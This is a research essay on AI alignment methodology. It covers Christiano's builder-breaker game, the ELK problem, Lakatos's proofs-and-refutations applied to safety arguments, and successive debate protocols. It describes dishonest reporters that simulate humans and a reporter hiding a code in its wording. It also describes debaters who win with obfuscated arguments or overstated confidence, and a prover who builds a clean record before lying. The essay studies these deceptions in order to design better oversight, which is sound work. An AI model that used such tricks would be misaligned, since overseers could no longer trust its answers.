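Their main reply is that a predictor of this kind is logically consistent and physically possible, which is enough under the worst-case standard. They also have three reasons for readers who reject that standard. First, Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, so a messy predictor probably presents the same difficulty along with others. Second, they tried other simple minds, including one that makes deductions in propositional logic, and found that similar counterexamples applied. Third, they thought it would be strange if a reporter that was honest about a messy mind had to lie about a tidy one,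 especially since they could describe what an honest reporter would do in the tidy case.

They conceded that messiness could change the size at which a scheme fails. As a caricature, a scheme that can handle Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters might handle a messy AI of up to 10¹², because most of the messy AI's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. That factor of a thousand would matter a lot to a developer, but the scheme would still fail under Christiano's method, which requires a scheme to work at any size. Christiano also thought that bigger and messier models could make things worse, because they are more likely to contain some part that people can understand but less likely to be understandable in every part.

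The builder can legitimately object that a simplified test case is unrealistic by naming an important property it leaves out and demanding a test case that includes it. For example, Christiano and colleagues treat human learning as a change from one Bayes net to another, and they would accept an objection that pointed to something about real learning that this misses.

### How low is the bar?

In a comment on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, asked how Christiano could tell that a failure story was strong enough that he should go back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah remembered people objecting around 2016 that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages using people who knew only one of them. He thought Christiano's later story, about a model that had learned off-camera facts from video,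 was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection, and he wanted to know what had changed.

Christiano replied that he treats a failure story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He thought he could probably have told one about every version of iterated amplification. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he had decided that it needed more fundamental additions. He took longer to reach that view partly because he had moved into applied work. He also saw no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. A plausible failure story is therefore enough for him to conclude that a scheme has a problem, but not to decide how long to keep trying to repair it.

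Shah also worried that such a low bar would let a breaker reject any scheme with the same story. The designers fail to consider some circumstance C, and training produces a heuristic H that works in every circumstance they did consider. Then C happens, H fails, and the system does something unsafe. None of this contradicts anything people know.

Christiano answered that this is basically where he starts, but that he then wants to know what about H and C gets people killed. He makes the story more concrete, backs up if he hits a contradiction, and after a limited number of attempts accepts that the story seems plausible. He can't keep adding detail until he has specified a billion parameters one by one, so he has to use judgment about when to stop. Shah agreed, and said he didn't think he could apply the method himself because he couldn't yet replicate Christiano's intuitions. This reliance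 on intuition is a weakness if researchers want to use the method to check one another's work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to use the same discretion when it judged its ELK contest, and it graded counterexamples by how much they assumed. If a reporter could defeat a proposal just by hiding a code in the wording of its answers, ARC decided that the counterexample needed no substantial new assumption and gave the proposal at most an honourable mention. Proposals that blocked this trick won prizes, because the reporter then had to hide its code in a complete, consistent story, which may take an impractical amount of computation.

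Another commenter proposed a scale of five approaches, based on what it takes to satisfy the people proposing a scheme:

1. **Naive alignment:** they can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. **Typical-case alignment:** they have tried hard to find failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case alignment:** they have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure.
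4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they can't think of a failure that is even logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** they can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI labs to stop at naive alignment and the better ones at typical-case alignment. Christiano's method seemed to belong at the third step, but the commenter pointed out that this depends on how strictly one reads the word "plausible". The method amounts to ordinary paranoia if the word is read loosely and to typical-case alignment if it is read strictly.

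Christiano didn't think he needed a firm line between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. The most plausible remaining failure could become steadily less plausible until it was obviously absurd. In the ELK report's defence of Bayes nets, a case need only be consistent and physically possible, which is closer to ordinary paranoia. Christiano saw the security mindset as a later stopping point. Researchers who had long searched without finding a failure story could ask why, and try to write an argument that there can't be one.

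### Putting probabilities on stories

Christiano sometimes adds an explicit assumption about the world and rejects every story that violates it. One commenter, who had designed an AI agent with built-in safety interlocks, asked whether a builder could use this to assume that a particular error was very unlikely. In this error, the agent wrongly predicts that removing its interlocks would leave its hardware intact and let it make more paperclips, so it plans to remove them. Such an error is possible, so a strict breaker could insist that it counts as a counterexample.

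*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* allows the commenter's argument, because it lets the builder argue merely that a scheme is probably safe. Demski gives the breaker two jobs. One is to attack an assumption by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The other is to find a hole in the reasoning by describing a case where all the assumptions hold and the outcome is still bad.

Suppose a builder argues that the diamond is safe because nobody can tamper with the camera and the camera shows a diamond. A breaker might challenge the first claim by describing a robber who bribes the camera technician. The breaker could also accept both claims and describe a robber who leaves the camera alone and swaps the diamond for a glass copy. The builder then has to give a more detailed argument or add an assumption, such as that nobody can make a good enough copy, and the breaker can attack that in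 turn.

Demski uses coins to show when a counterexample is too improbable to matter. The builder assumes that at least one coin will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins, the probability of all tails is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1%, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the probability has about 300 million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit, so the builder can ignore the possibility.

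Even a very rare failure matters when something is searching for it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes such cases from those where nothing is, and the distinction applies to the SmartVault. The vault's AI searches for the action sequence with the best-looking footage, so if one sequence in a trillion fakes a perfect result, a good enough search will find it. Gradient descent isn't a search for a dishonest reporter, so the risk depends on how common dishonest reporters are among those that training could produce. If they are rare, developers probably won't get one. The ELK report's human simulator shows that training could go wrong, but not how often it would. Researchers may still want a scheme that works however common such reporters are, and the worst case can be easier to analyse. A comment under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* calls the worst case the second-simplest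 assumption, after assuming that the problem never comes up.

A builder who does appeal to probabilities can't dismiss unlikely stories one at a time. Demski notes that one improbable counterexample may make it obvious that the breaker could produce many others, which together are too probable to ignore. The essay on worst-case thinking gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. That isn't very likely, but there may be a hundred other scenarios that are about as plausible. Suppose a breaker has forty such stories, each with a 0.5% chance of coming true, and they are independent. The chance that at least one does is

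1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%.

But this calculation is wrong when failure stories share a premise, as they often do. Suppose all forty require the predictor to use concepts that nobody can recognise. If that premise has a 2% chance of being true, and each story has a 25% chance of happening if it is, then each story has a 0.5% chance overall. The chance of at least one happening is only about 2%, because none can happen in the other 98% of cases. It would be 0.5% if the stories all came true together or not at all, and 20% if no two could come true together. A breaker who lists forty variations on one idea has therefore identified much less risk than the length of the list suggests.

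The guesses can also all be wrong in the same direction. If someone was too optimistic in every guess, and forty independent stories really have a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one failure is about 55%.

When many stories depend on one premise, that premise is worth testing. In the example with unrecognisable concepts, evidence that people can recognise the predictor's concepts would rule out all forty stories, while evidence that they can't would make at least one failure almost certain. Demski accepts that the builder can run such a test as the next move, but doubts that results from today's systems can support many confident conclusions about far more capable ones.

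## Does Lakatos's account of mathematical discovery describe the method?

Mathematicians also have to decide what to do when someone produces a strange case that doesn't fit a theorem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos catalogued their responses in a dialogue between a teacher and pupils. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the dialogue was published as four articles in 1963 and 1964, and as a book in 1976, after his death. Most of the pupils' responses have a counterpart in the builder-breaker game, but some that are harmless in geometry are dangerous in alignment.

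### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

The class that Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, describes is studying polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. In 1750, Leonhard Euler noticed a relation between the number of corners, or vertices (V), the number of edges (E) and the number of faces (F):

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler checked prisms, pyramids and other solids, and the formula held for those too. The teacher then presents a proof based on one by Augustin-Louis Cauchy from 1811. For the cube, it goes like this:

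1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. There is now one face fewer, so the total should be one: 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across every face that isn't a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each time, either one edge and one face disappear, or two edges, one vertex and one face do. Neither changes the total, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

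The total was one all along, so it must have been two before anyone cut out the first face.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter. Lakatos's teacher claims only that a proof is a thought-experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, or lemmas, and so gives critics more to attack. A builder's argument has the same use. It is hard to know how to attack the bare claim that a reporter will be honest, but easier to attack the claims that the labels are correct and that no dishonest reporter fits them equally well.

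### Local and global counterexamples

Lakatos calls a counterexample local if it refutes a lemma and global if it refutes the theorem itself. One pupil finds a local counterexample to step 3 by taking a triangle out of the middle of the flattened cube. This removes a face but no edges or vertices, so the number of vertices minus edges plus faces changes. The proof needs repair, but the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. When the teacher specifies that the triangles must come from the boundary, the pupil finds an order of removing them that splits the network in two. The teacher then has to weaken the claim to say only that some suitable order exists.

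The class also finds several global counterexamples:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube on top of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Star-shaped solid with 12 star-pentagon faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Simon Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube about a year after Cauchy's proof, when he saw crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

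Christiano's failure stories are meant to be global counterexamples, since they end in a bad outcome. Demski also lets the breaker attack a single assumption. That gives a local counterexample, which leaves open whether the scheme is safe. Local counterexamples are a more serious problem for a builder than for a geometer. If Cauchy's proof fails, a geometer can still check Euler's formula on a cube by counting its vertices, edges and faces, but a builder whose argument fails may have no other evidence that a future system would be safe.

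### Giving up, or blaming the counterexample

One pupil responds to the hollow cube with **surrender**, dropping the formula to try something completely different. The teacher objects that Columbus didn't reach India but still discovered something interesting. A person who surrenders learns only that the claim was false, and loses whatever the proof had right. Christiano gives up schemes readily, but he keeps more than this pupil would because he designs each new scheme around the failure of the last.

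A pupil called Delta prefers **monster-barring**, which means denying that the hollow cube is a polyhedron. Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, and that the hollow cube is two surfaces, one inside the other. Another pupil offers two pyramids joined along an edge, which form a single surface and give a total of 3. Delta now says that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies Euler's formula, which would end the argument. In a footnote, Lakatos quotes a real mathematician, Ludwig Schläfli, who in 1852 rejected the star-shaped solid as not genuine because it didn't satisfy the formula.

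If the breaker describes a reporter that calls a stolen diamond safe, and the builder then redefines "dishonest" to exclude that case, the builder is doing what Lakatos called monster-barring. The new definition saves the builder's claim, but the reporter's answer is still wrong. The ELK report also narrows its terms, by excluding questions whose answers are debatable, but it does so openly and in advance, so the breaker knows which counterexamples count.

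**Monster-adjustment** reinterprets the counterexample so that it supports the theorem. Later in Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil insists that the star-shaped solid is really made of 60 ordinary triangles, with 90 edges and 32 vertices, so 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. A classmate accepts both descriptions but points out that one of them still refutes the formula. A builder could similarly defend the human simulator by saying that it truthfully answers a different question, whether a viewer would think the diamond is safe. That is a fair description of what the simulator computes, but the owner asked whether the diamond is safe.

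### Changing the claim

**Exception-barring** means accepting the counterexample and restricting the theorem. A pupil called Beta says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the teacher mentions the joined pyramids, Beta adds another exception. Since nobody can know that such a list is complete, Beta then restricts the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This may be safe, but it leaves out many solids that satisfy the formula, and Beta chose convexity without checking whether Cauchy's proof depends on it.

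Christiano does the same when he rules out failure stories by adding an assumption about the world. His example in *My research methodology* is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. He thinks it is valuable to state such assumptions concretely and to explain why a failure is excusable when the story behind it is unrealistic.

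Assuming a situation away shows what safety would depend on, but it is riskier than the same move in geometry. A theorem about convex solids remains true even though hollow crystals exist. A situation that a builder has assumed away can still happen, and the AI will still act in it. The builder therefore also needs a reason to think the situation won't arise, or a way for developers to notice it in time.

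The teacher prefers **lemma-incorporation**, which uses the counterexample to find the faulty step and makes that step a condition of the theorem. A picture frame with one face removed can't be stretched flat, so step 1 fails, and the teacher restricts the formula to polyhedra for which step 1 works. The small cube on top of a larger one meets this condition but breaks step 2. The larger cube's top face is now a ring, and a single cut across a ring doesn't divide it in two. The teacher adds a condition that rules out such faces. The new theorem covers many solids that aren't convex, and its conditions explain why the formula holds for them.

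The logician Solomon Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, argued that ordinary logic can describe this move. The original claim is that everything with property A has property B:

∀x [A(x) → B(x)]

A counterexample has A but not B. The mathematician looks for a property L that the proof needs and the counterexample lacks, and claims instead that

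∀x [(A(x) ∧ L(x)) → B(x)]

Imitative generalisation fits this pattern. Let A mean that developers trained a system this way, and B that people can use it to tell whether the diamond is safe. The ontology-mismatch counterexample revealed the missing L, that the most predictive model still uses concepts people recognise. The revised claim is much weaker, but researchers can see from it what to investigate. Some designers of debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, similarly require that small errors in an argument not change its conclusion. A geometer can check a condition like L by looking at the solid, but a developer needs a way to check it inside a neural network, or to train the network so that it is true.

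### Assumptions nobody stated

The cylinder is a harder case. It has no vertices, so nobody can draw a diagonal on it, and in a technical sense every diagonal on it divides a face in two. It therefore seems to meet both of the teacher's conditions, yet it gives the wrong total. A pupil replies that everyone had assumed the faces would have diagonals. A classmate complains that this is Delta's trick again, with the hidden clause now in the proof instead of the definition.

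Under Lakatos's **method of proofs and refutations**, people should try to prove and refute a conjecture at the same time, list every lemma they can find, and look for counterexamples to the lemmas as well as to the conjecture. If a case satisfies every listed lemma and still refutes the conjecture, they should find the unstated lemma and add it to the list. Demski's breaker looks for the same sort of case when searching for a hole in the builder's reasoning.

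Not every added assumption is an improvement. One pupil remarks that the lemma "All polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would rule out the cylinder just as well. That lemma would also rule out the cube. Lakatos has the pupil insist that a new lemma must come from the thought-experiment itself. A builder who answered the story of the careful robber by assuming that robbers never rig the camera before stealing would be making the same mistake, because the assumption rules out one story without explaining why the training method failed.

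Adding conditions also makes a theorem apply to fewer cases. If the teacher had turned the first version of step 3 into a condition, the theorem would have covered only the tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Lakatos therefore adds a rule for counterexamples that are local but not global: try to replace the bad lemma with a better one before restricting the theorem. Similarly, a builder who only adds conditions may end up with a scheme that isn't safe for any system people want to build.

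### Can anyone specify a failure story?

A theoretical computer scientist testing an algorithm may begin with a vague hard case, such as a graph (a network of points and lines) with two dense clusters joined by only two lines. If anyone doubts the case, the scientist can write down every point and line. A failure story can never be that exact, and in *My research methodology* Christiano concedes that this makes computer scientists' intuitions about hard cases better grounded. But he considers it mostly a difference of degree, because computer scientists rarely write out the whole graph, and some toy failures can be made exact, down to the order in which an imaginary AI searches for proofs.

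A builder can reply that the breaker's counterexample couldn't exist, and Lakatos's catalogue largely leaves out this reply. The pupils in his dialogue argue about whether the hollow cube is a polyhedron, but none of them doubts that such an object could exist. Builders often do doubt that the breaker's case is possible, and sometimes they are right, as when Christiano found that his physics-simulation story was impossible. Rejecting a case as impossible isn't monster-barring, because it depends on a fact about the world and not on how a term is defined. The two sides can therefore disagree about what is possible as well as about what their terms mean.

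### From stories to definitions

The best result of Lakatos's method is a new concept. Feferman thought his clearest example was a theorem that Cauchy stated in 1821. Suppose someone adds up infinitely many continuous functions, whose graphs have no jumps, and the running total sₙ(x) settles down to some value f(x) at every point x. Cauchy argued that f must be continuous too. But mathematicians already knew of the series

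sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

whose graph is a row of sloping straight lines with sudden jumps between them. In 1826, Niels Abel barred the exception by restricting attention to a safer class of functions. Only in 1847 did Philipp Seidel go back to the proof and find what it had assumed. However small an error ε someone chooses, there must be a single N such that

|f(x) − sₙ(x)| < ε for all x and all n ≥ N

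Cauchy's wording allowed a different N at each point. Mathematicians now call the stronger condition uniform convergence.

Christiano hopes for something similar in alignment and cites early cryptography as a precedent. Besides semantic security, he mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. Researchers worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they had formal definitions of either. He says cryptographers still return to informal stories when they need a new definition. Most of theoretical computer science moves past the informal stage quickly, partly, he thinks, because the field prefers problems that are easy to formalise. He also argues that, because so few people work on alignment in his way, it isn't clear that they have spent unusually long at this stage.

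These precedents show that a field can start with stories and end with definitions, but fields that never got past stories are less likely to be picked as examples. The ELK report named two useful concepts that came out of failed schemes, the human simulator and ontology mismatch. It had no formal definition of what a model knows, which is probably the definition its builders needed most.

### Critics of Lakatos

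Feferman admired parts of Lakatos's work but complained that "he plays only one tune on a single instrument". Mathematicians often make progress without responding to a counterexample, by finding abstract concepts that organise a large subject, as they did with group theory. Lakatos also starts with a proof that is already well developed and doesn't explain how anyone thought of it. The builder-breaker method has the same gap, since it gives better instructions for attacking a scheme than for inventing one.

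Other writers have questioned how widely the account applies. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) notes that Lakatos never says how widely he means his ideas about definitions to apply. *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) describes real discussions among mathematicians that would make little sense as proofs and refutations.

Feferman also objected that Lakatos considers only claims of the form "everything with A has B", whereas many theorems say that something exists. Safety claims fit Lakatos's form well, since a builder says that a scheme works in every plausible case. But the larger question in alignment is whether there is any such scheme:

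∃s ∀c Safe(s, c)

Here s is a scheme and c is a plausible case. Each counterexample eliminates one scheme or one family of schemes, so another scheme might still work however many counterexamples the breaker finds. To show that no scheme works, Christiano would need his second end point, a general account of why alignment is impossible.

The most relevant objection here is that Lakatos says almost nothing specific to mathematics. Feferman thought Lakatos's "logic of mathematical discovery" would describe any process of reaching convictions rationally. If so, the builder-breaker method's resemblance to it is unsurprising and gives little reason to expect alignment researchers to have mathematicians' success. George Pólya, the mathematician who had suggested Euler's formula to Lakatos as an example, told Feferman that Lakatos's method amounted to working alternately on proofs and counterexamples.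 In Pólya's own version, someone who can't prove a claim tries to prove a weaker one, and someone who can't disprove it tries to disprove a stronger one. Following this advice, a stuck builder could try to show that a scheme works for one simple kind of predictor, and a stuck breaker could attack a more ambitious version of the scheme.

*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) lists Lakatos's six methods and argues that they carry over directly to automated proof, where a system could revise its concepts and conjectures as well as search for proofs. Alison Pease, Simon Colton and two colleagues built a program called HRL, in which "student" agents form conjectures and send the interesting ones to a "teacher", which arranges a discussion and may ask for changes. Starting from integers and division, HRL independently arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even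 number above two is the sum of two primes. A later paper by Pease, Lawrence and colleagues, *Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation*, applied formal theories of argument to the same kind of collaboration. This work suggests that Lakatos's methods are definite enough for a machine to follow, but HRL had the advantage of working with numbers, where a proposed counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is a single even number that anyone can check.

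## How have debate protocols changed under repeated counterexamples?

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. It has the longest documented sequence of proposals and refutations in alignment. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. The three researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth, so that people could supervise work too complicated to check directly. A counterexample published in 2020 broke the most ambitious version of debate. Researchers have since published three new protocols, the latest in 2026.

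A debate follows a single path through an argument, so the judge doesn't have to read everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The coder traces through the function to defend it, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to check a version number.

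Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time can use debate to get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, but Christiano hoped that a model's learned concepts would still guide it to the right part of a huge argument.

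### What human debates exposed

In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano tested the scheme with people in all the roles, using physics problems about topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string. They wanted judges who could reason but couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they accepted people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

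Barnes and Christiano changed the debate rules each time dishonest debaters found a new trick. When debaters dodged questions, a structured format required them to state specific claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. When debaters used vague wording and settled on a convenient meaning later, the opponent could cross-examine a copy of the debater saved at the time of the original statement. Because the debaters were people and couldn't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

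A dishonest debater could also exploit the scoring by overstating its confidence. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater looks more accurate 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore stopped counting wins and used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The researchers couldn't fix the last problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 1,000 subclaims that together imply it. One subclaim is false, but neither debater can tell which. A judge who checks one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees a true statement and the dishonest debater wins. The honest debater knows the original claim is false, but can say only that each subclaim has a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

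The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest debater may need 1,000 steps too. A dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge hears much the same exchange as before. The honest debater might argue that a flaw in this particular argument would be easy to find. But an expert may believe that because of a feel for the subject, gained from working through many similar problems, which is hard to defend in a debate.

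Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, A doesn't imply F, and if A is false, the first assertion is false. The liar can split each assertion again in a similar way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

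Another example is the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its prime factors. A liar can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Anyone who could tell which half was false at every stage could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no obvious way to distinguish them from honest ones.

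Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The human debates added evidence that people could create the problem in ordinary language, often and on purpose. But Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. The two still concluded that their earlier hope was too optimistic, and that judges could trust only arguments small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

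### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed the recursion in a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's instructions require human judgement at many points, such as whether a study has clear flaws. The first AI carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including its prediction of what a person would decide at each of these points. The second AI points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

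The honest side can always win because a person could judge every step, and both AIs can predict those judgements. The second AI goes through the same steps and looks for a difference. This takes only slightly more computation than doing the original task, however much computation the liar uses. The number of human judgements stays constant even if the task has millions of steps.

The first AI has to write out the whole argument in steps people can judge. That may be impossible if the AI relies on shortcuts it learned from enormous amounts of data. Suppose it can do a task in 1,000 of its own steps, each of which takes 1,000 human-sized steps to justify, so the full argument has a million steps. With recursion, the first AI could write out its own 1,000 steps and expand only the one its opponent chooses, for a total of 2,000. But the opponent may not know which step to choose, in which case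 the obfuscated argument succeeds again.

One proposed repair would let the second AI test whether the first can really solve the kind of subproblem it claims to have solved. In the example about factors, the second AI multiplies two primes of its own and gives the product to a fresh copy of the first AI. If the copy answers that the product has no factors in a range that contains one, the second AI can show that the answer is false, because it chose the primes. This repair requires an efficient way to make problems with known answers that look just like the ones in the debate.

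The same essay gives proof-of-work puzzles as a counterexample. In these puzzles, a computer has to find an input that a scrambling function turns into a required output. Making such a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A commenter added that the first AI could answer "I don't know". A co-author replied that this answer would count as evidence only if the test problem and the original were equally hard, and that they didn't know how to formalise that condition usefully. They were already working on a different protocol.

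### Asking for probabilities

That protocol was prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The game runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the claim under debate. Alice gets a small reward to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
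2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. If Bob's new probabilities disagree with his old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses.
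5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2.
6. At the last level, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise from each round to the next.

Suppose Alice splits the false claim with 1,000 subclaims into ten parts, each part into ten more, and each of those into ten again. Bob is sure the main claim is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He knows that one of the first ten parts is wrong but not which, so he gives each 90%. He gives each part 99% at the next level and 99.9% at the bottom. These numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the checks along the way. At the bottom she can say that 99.9% is too low, but if she doesn't know where the flaw is either, that doesn't help her. She gains 0.001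 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages to zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees about this game. Completeness means an honest Alice can earn a reward whatever Bob does, and soundness means Bob can limit Alice's reward if she lies. Completeness depends on a condition called stability, which requires that if Bob's probability for every subclaim is off by at most ε, his probability for the main claim is off by at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because ten errors of 0.1 can add up to certainty in the wrong answer. When a majority of the ten is enough and all ten are true, ρ is only 2.

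Stability limits how thinly Bob can spread a lie. If he is wrong about the main claim, he must be wrong by at least 1/ρ as much about some subclaim, or his numbers won't be consistent. The stakes go up by a factor of ρ at each level, so the smaller error costs him at least as much. With d levels, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward to at most

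P(Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. If Alice lies on 30% of the questions, she gets at most 70% of the honest reward, plus η. Training that maximises her reward should therefore teach her to answer correctly.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so Bob can counter a liar even if the liar's argument is fragile. In Lakatos's terms, the protocol incorporates a lemma, because its completeness theorem applies only to arguments with the stability that obfuscated arguments lack.

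The guarantees have limits that matter for training. Bob's strategy responds to one particular Alice, and it works only on average over many questions. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims he considers at once, which is why the example used three splits of ten instead of one split of 1,000. The proof constructs his strategy with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on a problem whose answer they don't know. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training still has to find it.

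Commenters on the protocol looked for further counterexamples. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes Alice and Bob have similar abilities and knowledge, and that the protocol could fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model. Another asked about a judge who is systematically biased, such as towards positive-sounding claims. Irving agreed that this could break the protocol, and noted that people love to be optimistic about new safety proposals, which is a particular concern if AI systems do safety research.

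### Has the original problem gone away?

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that split up questions. Barnes also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading.

The example with 1,000 subclaims shows why. Suppose Alice is honest and all 1,000 subclaims are true, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. His numbers are still consistent, and at the bottom Alice gains only 0.001 per debate, compared with the liar's average of zero. Telling the two apart would take roughly 1,000 debates, which is no better than checking subclaims at random. The new protocol stops the liar from profiting, but it gives very little advantage to an honest debater whose argument has the same structure.

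Jacob Pfau, a researcher who works with Irving, suggested that many people should still change their minds, because they hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that the 2020 post had always been about recognising honest arguments, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes seems to be right about the original problem. Pfau's point still matters for safety, because a protocol that fails to reward some good answers is less dangerous than one that rewards bad ones. But Christiano's rules also require a scheme to be competitive, and developers who can't reward their best systems for correct answers may use a less careful method.

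Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first is that the problem may be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. Participants in the 2020 experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The second is that a protocol might detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Even such a protocol wouldn't solve ELK, because a model may know things for which there is no argument a person could follow. The ELK report gives the same reason for doubting that debate alone would be enough.

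### Evidence that fails together

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a general recipe for stable arguments, based on a method that John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. For each point that needs a human judgement, Alice finds many independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote, so a few mistakes can't change the result. But the protocol never checks whether the evidence is independent. If people rely on this recipe, a mistake about independence can make the system unsafe, even though stability matters only for completeness.

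A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out how bad such a mistake could be. Suppose there are 101 pieces of evidence and each is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a majority are wrong is less than one in 10⁷⁰. If all 101 depend on the same flawed source, they are all wrong together 1% of the time, and adding more evidence doesn't help. Each piece has the same 1% error rate in both cases, so examining one alone wouldn't reveal the difference. Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.01, billions of pieces are worth no more than about 100 independent ones.

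The note's author, a self-taught newcomer, wrote that no specialist had checked it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already named the underlying problem. The note doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes independence. But the calculation is simple, and shared sources are a realistic worry when one model produces all the evidence. The author suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, but admits that a dishonest prover could build a clean record first.

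### The best possible check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with a random draw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit agreed beforehand, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most, and the debate moves on to that one. A human judges the final subclaim.

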